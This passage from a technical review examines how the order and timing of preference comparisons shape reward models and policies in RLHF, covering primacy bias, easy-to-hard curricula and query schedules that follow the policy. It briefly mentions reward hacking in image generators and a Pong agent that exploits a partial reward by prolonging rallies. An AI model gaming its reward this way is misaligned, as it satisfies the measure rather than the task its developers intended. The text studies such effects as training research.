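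If reward models suffer from the same bias, retraining from the original weights on all comparisons so far should prevent it, because this amounts to a full reset that keeps the buffer. The usual single pass through the data also helps, because heavy reuse of early data made the bias severe. The risk is greatest for a team that keeps training the same network on a growing pool of comparisons, since the oldest ones then get the most updates.

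A closer analogue of a reward model than an agent, though, is a world model, a network that learns to predict how the environment responds to actions so that the agent can practise on its predictions. Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023) studied systems with world models in a follow-up, *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*. In a simulated hopping task, resetting the agent made performance worse. Performance kept improving up to 40 agent updates per step, but dropped sharply when they updated the world model five or ten times as often as usual, even though that was still at most one update per 25 steps.

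When the last two layers of the world model were reset instead, performance improved on three of four robot tasks at the highest of those update rates. With another algorithm, DreamerV2, the average score on 20 tasks rose only from 762 to 783, well within the margin of error. Qiao and colleagues explain the difference by how much data each part trains on. The agent has plenty of slightly noisy generated experience, which makes overfitting unlikely, while the world model has only the scarce real data. A reward model is like the world model in this respect, since human judgements are scarce while the policy can generate as many answers as needed.

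### Is early overfitting the real cause?

Klein and colleagues report that research has moved away from the idea that networks overfit their early data and never get over it. More recent work points to changes that researchers can measure inside the network:

- *Dead or dormant neurons* give zero or almost no output whatever the input, so part of the network goes unused.
- *Growing weights* make the error change more abruptly as training adjusts the network, and can push neurons into ranges where they barely respond.
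- *Rank collapse* means that the network's internal features vary in only a few independent ways, so it represents different inputs almost identically and has trouble giving them different values.

On this account, the content of the first examples matters less than the amount of training and how much the training targets have shifted. Heavy reuse of early data would worsen plasticity loss but would not be its root cause, since agents that reuse their data very little also lose plasticity. General-purpose methods that keep weights and activations in a moderate range often work better than techniques designed to preserve plasticity.

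The newer explanations also have gaps. Klein and colleagues write that it is unclear whether dormant neurons cause the loss or are only a symptom. They also describe an experiment in which resets beat a method designed to make the error change more smoothly, even though the networks with resets had the more abrupt error surface. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained image generators against fixed reward models, using a critic, a network that estimates rewards for half-finished images. They found that dormant neurons in the critic limited reward hacking, whereas the active ones seemed to carry the primacy bias.

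The damage is not always permanent, either. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the 100,000 early updates with agents that learn from images, this time on 2,000 experiences. Randomly altering the images during training reduced the loss of plasticity and helped the agents recover afterwards.

If the newer account is right, reward models should be less vulnerable than agents. An agent's value network, which predicts future rewards, learns from targets that include its own predictions, and these targets shift and grow as the agent improves. Klein and colleagues describe large, moving numerical targets as a leading suspected cause of the problem. For a reward model, the label on a comparison stays the same, and the Bradley-Terry loss only trains the network to classify which answer won. However, the answers change as the policy improves, and Klein and colleagues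 cite evidence from ordinary supervised learning that a network which starts on a small part of the data can generalise worse even after it has seen the rest. A reward model that starts with the first week's batch is in a similar position.

### Tests on reward models

Few studies test this view directly. The closest one for language examines the effect of pretraining, before the model sees any comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two language models, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings. They then used each reward model to score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based model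 gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love".

With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first 4,000 updates, and stayed roughly constant for the remaining two thirds of training. In further runs with different amounts of data, the difference largely disappeared after around 100,000 comparisons. Reward models based on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from those based on the other two after that many comparisons.

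Gradient starvation would produce a bias that shrinks and then levels off, but there are other explanations. Few comparisons between chatbot answers set achievement against relationships, so the later data may have provided little evidence about which to prefer. The team also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, which may have limited how much the model could change. The lasting influence came from pretraining on vast amounts of text, not from the first preference queries. If anything, this weakens the claim that the first queries are decisive, because the network already has strong biases before it is trained on them.

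Two robotics papers changed the kind of feedback partway through training, with opposite results. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) trained a reward model on demonstrations, then switched to preferences at step 400,000. The model's gradient immediately fell almost to zero, and the model stopped changing. It performed far worse than an alternative that kept the demonstration-based reward and learned a separate correction to it. This is the clearest case of lock-in in a reward model, but the switch also changed the loss function, so the order of the data was not the only difference.

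*RIME* (2024) reports a reward model that did keep learning after its early training. It first learned to imitate an intrinsic reward, a signal the robot generates for itself in order to explore, and then learned from preferences. This worked better than starting from random weights. The scale of the early targets may help explain the contrast. The output of such reward models often passes through tanh, which flattens out near −1 and 1, where the gradient vanishes. *RIME* rescaled its early targets to stay inside those limits, so its reward model was less likely to get stuck there.

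A proper test would train two copies of a reward model on the same comparisons in different orders. One would start with pairs in which the better answer is longer, the other with pairs in which it is shorter, and both would then be tested on new pairs in which the better answer is shorter. There seems to be no published experiment like this on reward models. Some developers don't seem to expect early data to be decisive. *Command A* (2025) describes a reward model trained first on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then on 350,000 high-quality ones. It scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better answer. But the paper gives no result for the reverse order, and the second stage also used smaller batches and a learning rate less than a tenth as high.

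## The view that easy comparisons should come first

If early comparisons shape a network as strongly as the lock-in view holds, developers have a reason to choose them deliberately. The usual proposal is an easy-to-hard curriculum. In the example of the emails to the professor, training would start with a choice between a polite reply and a rude one, and end with a choice between two polite apologies.

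*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) traces easy-to-hard training to a 2009 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which found that networks converged better with examples in that order than in random order. Later work also reported better accuracy on new data. Most studies that test the idea on preference data train a policy with DPO. The main exception is *Curriculum-RLAIF*, in which Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained separate reward models on data in several orders, but compared the orders only through the resulting policies.

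### Why easy pairs might help

One argument for putting easy comparisons first is that hard pairs have noisier labels and are harder to learn. Lin and colleagues took a dataset of summaries in which human labellers had rated their confidence in each choice, and had a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judge the same pairs. The less confident the labellers had been, the less often the model agreed with them. A smaller reward model, trained in the conventional way on AI labels, also made more mistakes on the pairs with low human confidence.

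Suppose labels are right 95% of the time on easy pairs and 60% of the time on hard ones. A new reward model gives both outputs about the same score, so under the Bradley-Terry formula each comparison pushes the gap between the scores by 0.5 in the direction of the label. The average push towards the right answer is 0.45 for easy pairs but 0.10 for hard ones, because most of the pushes from hard pairs cancel out. Relative to random variation, the push from one easy comparison is about as reliable as the average push from a hundred hard ones.

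A curriculum postpones this noise but doesn't remove it, because the wrong labels are in the data whatever the order. Postponing them helps if they do more damage early in training, while the network is still forming its features. With a convex loss and enough training, the order would make no difference.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a second argument, about the steadiness of the updates. In DPO, each update is the product of a weight w and a direction g. The weight is one minus the probability that the policy implies for the observed choice, and the direction raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The variance of the updates is then roughly

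(average w)² × variance of g + (average squared length of g) × variance of w

They attribute the first term mainly to complex prompts, for which the policy has no consistent standard for a good answer, and the second to pairs of similar quality, whose weights fluctuate more. A curriculum that sorts only by the gap between the answers would not reduce the noise from complex prompts.

The second half of this argument cannot apply at the start of DPO, when every implicit reward is zero, so every pair has a weight of exactly 0.5 and the weights have no variance. The measurements are also hard to interpret. Variance rose about threefold from simple to complex prompts, as predicted. But it also rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2 from "low" to "high" distinguishability, which contradicts the prediction if "high" means that the better answer is more obvious. The labels may instead refer to difficulty,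 since Li and colleagues elsewhere number their categories so that higher means harder.

Starting with easy pairs could also do harm. The pairs that are easiest to tell apart may differ mainly in something conspicuous, such as length. A reward model that learns to rely on length may then get too little gradient to learn other features, a problem called gradient starvation. The lock-in view therefore gives a reason to start with pairs that are hard because conspicuous features don't show which response is better.

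### What counts as easy

Before sorting the pairs, a developer needs a number for the difficulty of each one. Researchers have used at least five:

- *Rating gap.* Many datasets come with a quality rating for each answer, usually from a language model. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, subtract the rating of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one. This costs nothing, but in UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs, about half the gaps are below one point.
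- *Reward distance.* A separate, already trained reward model scores both answers, and the measure is the absolute difference, |r(A) − r(B)|. Lin and colleagues found that it rose with the confidence of human labellers.
- *The model's own margin.* This is the same difference, calculated with the reward model that is in training. It changes as the model learns, so the developer has to recalculate it.
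- *Similarity to the model's own answer.* Kumar and colleagues let the untrained policy answer the prompt, then measure how much closer its answer is in meaning to the safe reply than to the unsafe one. The pair is easy if the policy already leans towards the safe reply.
- *Prompt complexity.* Li and colleagues sample several answers to a prompt and measure how much they vary in perplexity, which is how surprising a language model finds a text. On 500 prompts, this had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of complexity. Its correlation with the quality gap was only 0.12, so it captures something different.

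These measures can produce very different orders. Pang and colleagues found that pairs with a large rating gap also tended to have a large reward distance, but the two texts in these pairs tended to be closer together in an embedding, a numerical representation of a text's meaning. If a developer treats a large embedding distance as a sign that a pair is easy, the resulting order will partly reverse the order based on ratings.

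The model's own margin is also a flawed measure because it is an absolute difference, so a pair counts as easy even when the model gives a much higher score to the answer people rejected. If a reward model has begun to score answers by length, the pairs with the largest difference in length will count as easiest and come first. Training on these pairs first could strengthen the model's reliance on length, or correct it early if people preferred the lower-scoring answer in many of them.

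### Curriculum-RLAIF

Lin and colleagues avoided most of the scoring by generating pairs whose difficulty they could predict. Their labels come from AI rather than people, a variant called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The reward model trains on four kinds of pair in turn, each making up a quarter of the data:

1. *Contrastive pairs* set an answer that the language model wrote under instructions to do well against one it wrote under instructions to do badly.
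2. *Lower bridging pairs* set an ordinary answer, written without such instructions, against a deliberately bad one.
3. *Upper bridging pairs* set a deliberately good answer against an ordinary one.
4. *Random pairs* consist of two ordinary answers, and Llama 3.3 70B chooses between them.

In the first three stages, the instructions determine the label, so only a quarter of the pairs need a judge. These labels are reliable only if the language model follows the instructions. When GPT-4o checked the bridging pairs, it preferred the supposedly worse answer in 11% to 15% of those written by Gemma 2B, 4% to 9% of those by Llama 3 8B, and 1% to 3% of those by Qwen2.5 32B.

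The team trained a policy against each reward model. GPT-4o then compared the policy's answers with those of the original language model on 1,000 prompts, separately for harmlessness, helpfulness and summary quality. To test order, the team also trained reward models on the same four blocks in reverse and shuffled order. The table gives the share of comparisons that the Llama 3 8B policies won. "Mixture" means all four kinds of pair.

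| Pairs | Training order | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | not sorted | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Random only | largest own margin first | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Mixture | largest own margin first | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Mixture | four stages, easy to hard | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Mixture | stages shuffled | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Mixture | stages reversed | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

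Reversing the stages lowered performance by 0.11 to 0.13. Performance also fell for the other two models, by 0.10 to 0.13 for Gemma and 0.06 to 0.08 for Qwen. The order test has no error bars, but in the main experiments the standard deviation over five runs was at most 0.04, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The policies differed only in the reward model they trained against, so the order of the comparisons must have changed the reward models in a way that affected the policies' performance.

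### Order or ingredients?

The full method beat conventional training by 0.05 to 0.07 on Llama 3 8B, but it changed both the order and the pairs. The second row of the table changes only the order, sorting ordinary random pairs by the model's own margin. This added 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05 for Llama; 0.07, 0.02 and 0.05 for Gemma; and 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02 for Qwen. Several of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs.

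Sorting by the scores of a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model was even less reliable. On Llama 3 8B, it lowered harmlessness and helpfulness by 0.03 each and raised summarisation by 0.04.

The types of pairs used also affected the results. When the team kept the sorting by own margin but switched from random pairs to the mixture, the win rates rose by another 0.02, 0.02 and 0.05. Another variant left out the bridging pairs. It also ran from easy to hard, starting with contrastive pairs alone and gradually replacing them with random ones. However, its scores of 0.86, 0.91 and 0.88 were 0.04 to 0.07 below the full curriculum, and it did no better than the shuffled stages on harmlessness.

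Order therefore seems to matter little among similar pairs and a lot among blocks of very different ones. The large effect could mean that an easy start helps, or that training in separate blocks does harm unless the blocks happen to come in a suitable order. To tell which, one would need to train a reward model on the mixture with all the pairs shuffled individually, as most developers would do. Lin and colleagues did not do this; their shuffled version only rearranges the four blocks. If individual shuffling scored 0.93, the curriculum would add nothing on harmlessness, and the reversed order would just be worse than ordinary training.

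The last block may also matter more than the first. The easy-to-hard order ends with random pairs, which most resemble the answers the policy will write, while the reversed order ends with exaggerated contrasts that the policy will rarely produce. The variant without bridging pairs is some evidence against this explanation, since it also ended with random pairs and did not do especially well. A better test would keep the random pairs last and reverse the other three stages.

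The team also measured the reward models directly, by how often they agreed with human labels. On Llama 3 8B, the curriculum raised accuracy from 71% to 77% for harmlessness, from 76% to 81% for helpfulness and from 82% to 89% for summaries. The improvement on summaries was most notable for pairs that the human labellers had been unsure about. These figures, the study's only ones for reward models themselves, compare the full method with conventional training on random pairs. The paper gives no accuracy for reward models trained with reversed or shuffled stages, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from order.

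Developers may choose between the two methods based on how much computation each needs. Sorting by the model's own margin in four stages means scoring all the pairs, then the remaining three quarters, then the remaining half, for a total of 2.25 times the dataset. Ordering by the four kinds of pair requires no scoring. The kinds also overlap in difficulty, and Lin and colleagues suspect that this variety within each stage helps the reward model generalise. If so, a strict sort would not be the ideal curriculum.

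### Safety training with DPO

Kumar and colleagues provide a cleaner test of order, though of policies. They trained three language models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, starting from versions whose built-in safeguards had been removed. After discarding pairs with unsuitable labels, they had about 10,900 comparisons between a safe and an unsafe answer. They compared five methods:

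- *Standard DPO* takes the pairs in random order.
- *Sequential* takes the same pairs from easy to hard and changes nothing else.
- *Sqrt-Competence* samples from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and grows to include the rest.
- *Curri-DPO* splits the pairs into three stages of rising difficulty, shuffles within each stage, and makes the current policy the new reference policy after each one.
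- *Staged-Competence*, their own method, combines the three stages with a growing pool inside each.

The table averages the results over the three language models. Accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the policy gives the safe answer a higher probability. The last column shows the share of harmful answers to three sets of dangerous requests that differ from the training data.

| Method | Accuracy on new pairs | Harmful answers |
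|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 86.2% | 23.5% |
| Sequential | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| Sqrt-Competence | 86.2% | 13.9% |
| Curri-DPO | 88.1% | 19.1% |
| Staged-Competence | 88.0% | 9.9% |

Sorting alone left accuracy unchanged but reduced harmful answers in all nine combinations of model and test set. Some of these reductions are small compared with the variation between runs. On one test, the rate for Qwen3 8B fell from 45.9% to 41.2%, while the standard deviation for standard DPO was 10.3 points. Still, the consistent direction is some evidence of a real effect. If reward models behave the same way, the usual test of accuracy on pairs similar to the training data could miss an effect of order that appears only on unfamiliar outputs.

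The larger reductions come from methods that change more than the order. With the growing pool, the share of pairs available for sampling is roughly the square root of the share of training completed, so half the pairs are available after a quarter of the run. Early on, a few easy pairs fill every batch. If d is a pair's rank in difficulty, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, the policy trains on it about

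2 × (1 − d)

times as often as it would with uniform sampling. The easiest pairs get about twice their normal share and the hardest almost none. Sqrt-Competence is therefore partly a way of discarding hard pairs. The two staged methods also move the reference policy, which lets the final policy drift further from its starting point.

Models trained with Staged-Competence scored 0.9 to 3 points lower on MMLU, a set of general-knowledge exam questions, than models trained with standard DPO. Kumar and colleagues did not try a hard-to-easy order, so their comparison shows that a sorted order can beat a random one, but not that easy pairs must come first.

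### What to do with the hard pairs

Developers can leave out hard pairs if they are noisy, and some do. Pang and colleagues first used DPO to train separate policies on three sets of 5,000 pairs, with large, medium and small rating gaps. Results became steadily worse as the gaps shrank. A probable reason is likelihood displacement. DPO only has to widen the difference between the likelihoods of two answers, and when the answers are nearly the same, it may do so by making both less likely, including the one people preferred.

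A separate reward model doesn't have this problem because it doesn't write answers, and lowering both answers' scores by the same amount doesn't change how they compare. This reason for postponing or dropping close pairs therefore applies only to DPO, while the argument from label noise applies to both methods.

Pang and colleagues kept the hard pairs but changed how the policy learns from them. Their method, MixDPO, sorts the comparisons by rating gap, uses DPO on the easier ones, and then trains the policy to imitate the preferred answer in the 7,387 closest pairs. With Llama 3 8B, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 test questions, rose from 16.8% with standard DPO to 36.7%. When corrected for answer length, the win rate rose from 9.4% to 14.4%. On another test, Arena-Hard, it fell from 20.4% to 16.6%.

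Most of these comparisons change both the loss and the order, so the gains don't show how much the curriculum itself helps. The team reports that sorting alone also beat random order on AlpacaEval 2, but the order may have helped indirectly. The learning rate follows a cosine curve that shrinks the steps as training goes on, so a sorted run takes its smallest steps on the hardest pairs. A shuffled run that gave those pairs less weight might do equally well.

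The method is also sensitive to which pairs it treats as hard. The length-corrected win rate was 14.4% when the team sorted by rating gap, 8.8% when it sorted by distance in an embedding and 7.1% when it sorted by reward distance. The last two are below standard DPO, although those runs also used a learning rate ten times lower. The team also swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth, and the win rate fell to 8.7%. If the order of neighbouring groups of close pairs matters this much, noisy ratings could easily cancel the benefit.

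Li and colleagues argue that sorting by the gap between answers is too crude. They divided UltraFeedback into groups by both prompt complexity and the clarity of the preference, and found that a standard DPO policy's win rate differed by 22.2% between the easiest and hardest groups. Among groups with equally clear preferences, it still differed by up to 15% depending on the prompts. Their curricula either follow one of four fixed routes through these groups or choose the route based on the policy's progress, and they report that the second approach worked best. With the fixed routes, they also update the reference policy when the policy has drifted too far, so order is again not the only change. The 22.2% difference shows which comparisons are difficult after ordinary training, but doesn't show that a different order would make them easier.

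### When an easy start does worse

Reinforcement learning on programming problems provides a counterexample. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data and Curricula*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write code, rewarding each program that passed its tests. These experiments trained a policy without using preferences or a learned reward model.

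Starting with easy problems gave faster progress and better results on easy test problems, but weaker results on harder ones. Starting with medium problems and then moving to easier ones gave more balanced results, with better performance on medium test problems but little improvement on hard ones. When training turned to the easier problems, after about 20,000 steps, performance on medium and hard ones stopped rising and sometimes slipped. Starting with the hardest problems slowed learning and made the three runs differ much more. Sampling all levels evenly throughout was not ideal either, because the easy problems dominated.

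Sancaktar and colleagues attribute the drawback of starting with easy problems to reduced exploration. A policy's answers become less varied as it trains, so if it spends its most varied period on problems it can already solve, it is less likely to find solutions to difficult ones later. This objection to easy-first training doesn't apply to a reward model, which doesn't explore because its pairs and labels are given.

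The main objection to starting with hard problems doesn't carry over to reward models either. A policy that fails every attempt at a hard problem gets no reward and learns nothing, whereas a reward model gets an update from every labelled comparison, however close the pair. The overfitting to easy problems may carry over, though. The team also trained separate policies on about 3,000 problems of a single difficulty level. Those trained on medium problems did at least as well overall as those trained on easy ones, and better on medium and hard test problems. A reward model that sees mostly obvious contrasts could similarly do well on those and poorly on close calls.

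### Ordering whole reward models

A curriculum can also consist of a series of reward models. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) considered simulated robots that serve many users, with a separate reward model fitted to each user's preferences, such as how fast the robot should run. Every reward model matched at least 90% of its user's true preferences on new pairs, but training a policy from scratch was very difficult with some of them.

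CurriPO trains policies on easier reward models first, then uses them as starting points for harder ones. It keeps a copy of the policy from every stage and tests all the copies against every user's reward model. It sets aside users whom no copy yet serves reasonably well and picks the worst-served user from the rest. It then trains a new policy for that user, starting from the copy that suits them best, and repeats. A KL penalty keeps each new policy close to the copy it started from.

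Kim and Choi tested whether the order mattered by shuffling the intermediate reward models in the series that had led to each of five difficult target speeds. They kept the number of stages and the amount of training per stage the same. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how close the robot's speed is to the user's target.

| Target speed | CurriPO's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
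| 2 | 0.613 | 0.428 |
| 3.75 | 0.559 | 0.212 |
| 4.5 | 0.433 | 0.159 |
| 4.75 | 0.441 | 0.147 |
| 5 | 0.445 | 0.128 |

The random order did worse on all five targets. This result is about policies, because the reward models were trained before the curriculum began and did not change. Iterated RLHF is similar in that a policy also trains against a series of reward models, and an early one can bring the policy within reach of behaviour that a later one rewards. Even the random order did much better than no series at all. A policy trained directly for a speed of 5 had a satisfaction of 0.001, and eight times as much training did not improve it.

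## The view that questions should follow the policy as it improves

On the fourth view, developers should keep asking people about whatever the policy currently produces. A reward model only needs to be accurate on the outputs it has to score, and those outputs change as the policy learns. Many useful comparisons can't exist when a project starts. For example, nobody can compare two of the policy's polite apologies to professors while it still writes them curt replies. This view concerns the order in which developers collect comparisons, whereas a curriculum orders comparisons they already have. Most of the evidence comes from reward models for simulated robots and video games. Researchers usually judged these reward models by how well the resulting policies performed.

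### Why a reward model goes out of date

As the length example showed, the best-fitting reward model can depend on which answers people compared. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this to a language model in training. If L(θ) is the average loss of a reward model with weights θ on the current policy's answers, then

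L(θ_start) ≥ L(θ_now)

where θ_start are the best weights for the starting policy's answers and θ_now are the best for the current ones. More comparisons between the starting policy's answers don't help, because they only bring training closer to θ_start.

The two losses are equal if a single set of weights reproduces all of people's preferences, but Ackermann and colleagues assume that there is generally no such set. Even if one exists, a limited number of comparisons may not be enough to find it.

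Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a matching argument for agents that act over many steps. Suppose the reward model's average error is at most ε in the situations the current policy visits. Suppose also that the value network, which estimates future rewards, adds an average error of at most α. The estimate of how much true reward the policy will collect is then off by at most

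ε / (1 − γ) + α

on average, where γ is the weight that each step's reward carries relative to the step before. With γ at 0.99, the first term is 100ε, so small errors in the reward model matter a great deal where the policy goes. Errors elsewhere don't appear in the formula at all. However, the formula only covers how well the agent can evaluate its current behaviour. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will recognise something better that it has never tried.

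### Asking every question at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested the idea by gathering all the queries at the start of training instead of throughout it. A program replaced the labellers and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. It answered 700 queries for each robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game.

The policies trained on early queries alone did poorly. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and maximising that part could lead to bizarre behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. This was probably because an agent early in training often misses the ball but rarely gets it past the opponent, so early clips show many points lost and few points won. The team concluded that feedback generally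 has to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

The later paper *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) suggests that the questions have to follow the particular policy being trained. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, in which labels had arrived throughout, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents were not significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. They were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

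The frozen reward models had learned from both early and late behaviour, so a lack of late comparisons can't be the whole explanation. The labels covered one agent's behaviour, and another agent could behave differently and encounter errors that nobody had corrected.

### How many questions to ask early

Christiano and colleagues called their declining rate of queries label annealing. It was a compromise between asking everything at the start and letting the policy learn from a nearly random reward. The rate is proportional to

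T₀ / (T + T₀)

where T is the amount of training so far. They set T₀ to 2 million steps for robots and 5 million frames for Atari. The rate falls to half its initial value when T reaches T₀, and to a tenth when T reaches nine times T₀.

The comparisons made before this schedule began used clips from an untrained policy that acted at random. They made up a quarter of the total for robots and numbered 500 for each Atari game. For Atari, the team also trained the reward model for 200 passes before the policy began to learn, to reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy" from an untrained reward model. Here the worry is that the policy will lock in. An agent that has learned to hide in a corner produces only clips of hiding, and comparing them won't teach the reward model much about the rest of the game.

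The Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would carry enough weight. In a run with 5,500 labels, the comparisons from the random policy therefore dropped out of the training data well before the end.

The human contractors labelled at an uneven pace instead of keeping to the schedule, which could concentrate their labels on narrow parts of a game. Christiano and colleagues list this as one possible reason human labels were often less effective than the same number of simulated ones.

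### Better first questions

Clips from a random policy make poor questions. A robot that twitches on the floor visits few different positions, and it is hard to say which of two twitches is better. In *PEBBLE* (2021), Lee, Smith and Abbeel therefore let the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone gave feedback. During this phase, the agent's reward for reaching a state s was

log ‖s − s_k‖

where s_k is the k-th nearest state among all those it had visited so far. The reward is high when the agent is far from anything it has done before, so it learns to produce varied and more coherent movements. The first preference queries then compare clips of these movements.

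In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues also changed how the agent uses old experience, by recalculating every stored reward after each update to the reward model. The agent trains on random samples from a replay buffer, which requires much less practice than learning only from new experience. Each stored step includes a reward from the reward model in use at the time. Without recalculation, after several updates the agent would be learning from the scores of several different reward models at once. Recalculating the rewards takes no human work, because the new reward model scores the old steps.

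The team tested both changes on a four-legged robot that learned to walk from 1,400 queries. Relabelling alone improved performance significantly, and the exploration phase made learning faster and the final policy better. In a separate demonstration with human feedback, they taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 queries, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used 900. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the exploration phase can't explain the whole reduction in queries.

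PEBBLE's questions don't strictly follow the policy, because the first ones are designed to cover a wide range of behaviour, most of which a trained policy will never repeat.

### Does the schedule matter?

Ibarz and colleagues also used label annealing. They collected 500 of their 6,800 labels first and the rest at the declining rate over 50 million steps, so half of the later labels came in roughly the first 12 million steps. They tried smaller totals of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, but shrank the whole schedule in proportion each time, so their results show the effect of having fewer labels, not the effect of collecting them earlier or later.

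Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of the schedule in *B-Pref*, a set of standard tests for learning from preferences. They trained PEBBLE agents with the same total number of queries at a constant, declining or rising rate. The declining schedule doubled the size of the first batch and the rising one halved it. Over ten runs per schedule, neither gave a big gain over the constant rate in most environments.

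The small differences between the three schedules are consistent with the experiment that put all the queries at the start, because under all three, developers continued to ask questions as the policy changed. The results suggest that developers should spread their questions out but needn't worry much about the exact rate. The differences may also be small because PEBBLE picks its clips from stored experience, so a question late in training may be about something the agent did much earlier.

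### Questions about behaviour the policy has abandoned

Hu and colleagues argue that this mismatch, which they call query-policy misalignment, wastes much of the feedback. They demonstrate it with an agent that has to get from (1, 1) to (10, 10) as fast as possible, moving at most one unit along each axis per step. The agent gets only eight comparisons in the whole run, each between two five-step clips, and a program marks the clip that stays closer to the goal as preferred.

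One experiment compared three ways of choosing clips for preference queries: at random from all stored experience, by ensemble disagreement from the same experience, and from recent behaviour only. The first two mostly picked clips from places the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned much faster with recent clips, and the resulting reward model discouraged detours more strictly than the true reward did.

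On three harder tasks, in which simulated robots learned to walk or run, PEBBLE also selected clips of actions that the current policy was unlikely to take. When the selection was restricted to recent clips and nothing else changed, the clips became much more typical of the policy and its performance improved considerably.

Their full method, QPA, makes three changes to PEBBLE:

- *Recent queries.* It picks clips at random from the agent's latest 10 attempts at most tasks, and from the latest 30 or 60 at the three manipulation tasks. It needs only one reward model, because it doesn't measure disagreement.
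- *Hybrid replay.* Half of each batch for training the agent comes from the recent attempts and half from the whole replay buffer. With uniform sampling, the value network would get little training on the situations where the reward model is now most accurate.
- *Data augmentation.* It cuts each labelled pair of 50-step clips into 20 pairs of shorter clips with the same label.

The last change is unrelated to following the policy, so comparing QPA with PEBBLE somewhat overstates the benefit of recent queries. When the changes were added one at a time, recent queries helped, but the full gain required combining them with hybrid replay. Augmentation usually helped a little more. The table shows average scores over five runs, with the last column for an agent trained on the true reward.

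| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged robot, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged robot, walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 60 | 301 | 529 | 812 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Cheetah, running | 140 | 499 | 648 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
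| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing up | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing up | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

On every task in the table, the proportional advantage was largest with the fewest queries. With 60 queries, QPA's walking score was more than three times PEBBLE's, but with 150 it was only one and a half times as high. We would expect this from the argument, because using some labels on behaviour that no longer matters does less harm when a team has plenty of them.

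In the main comparison, QPA had a higher average than PEBBLE on all nine tasks. But on seven of them the gap was smaller than the standard deviation of PEBBLE's scores, so QPA's lead across all the tasks is better evidence than any single result. QPA also did better in a small test with 100 human labels from two people.

The contrast between recent and old behaviour may be smaller than it sounds. In the listed settings, PEBBLE's query buffer has a size of 100 and QPA's has a size of 10 for most tasks. If both sizes are measured in attempts, the experiments compared the last 10 attempts with the last 100, not with the agent's whole history.

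Hu and colleagues also tested whether QPA should ask about more than the agent's recent attempts. When they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent attempts, performance on the movement tasks declined. They explain that queries from the whole buffer identify promising behaviour only by chance, while queries about recent attempts reliably improve what the agent is doing now.

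Clips can also be too recent. Enlarging the buffer from 10 attempts to 50 removed the improvement in four-legged running, but shrinking it to 5 didn't always help. Clips from a handful of attempts are often so similar that the reward model learns little from comparing them. *STAIR* (2025) adds the condition that both clips in a pair should come from the same stage of a task. It filters out pairs that mix stages, such as a clip of a robot reaching for a door handle and one of it pulling the door open.

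### What the policy has left behind

A replay buffer only contains things the agent has already done. The test with 20% and 50% of queries therefore measures the value of asking about past behaviour, and it suggests that new questions about old behaviour are a poor use of scarce labels. But QPA keeps all its old answers, so if people judged the agent worse for falling over earlier in training, those comparisons still train the reward model.

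Discarding old labels is riskier. The Atari experiments kept at most 3,000 labels, so later training data might have contained few examples of a beginner's mistakes. With few examples to correct it, the reward model could have gradually come to score those mistakes too highly, and the policy might have started making them again.

Following the policy closely can also hide a flaw that has spread to all its outputs. Suppose a chatbot has started to pad its answers, and a share q of them are padded. If a pair consists of two random answers, the chance that exactly one is padded is

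2q(1 − q)

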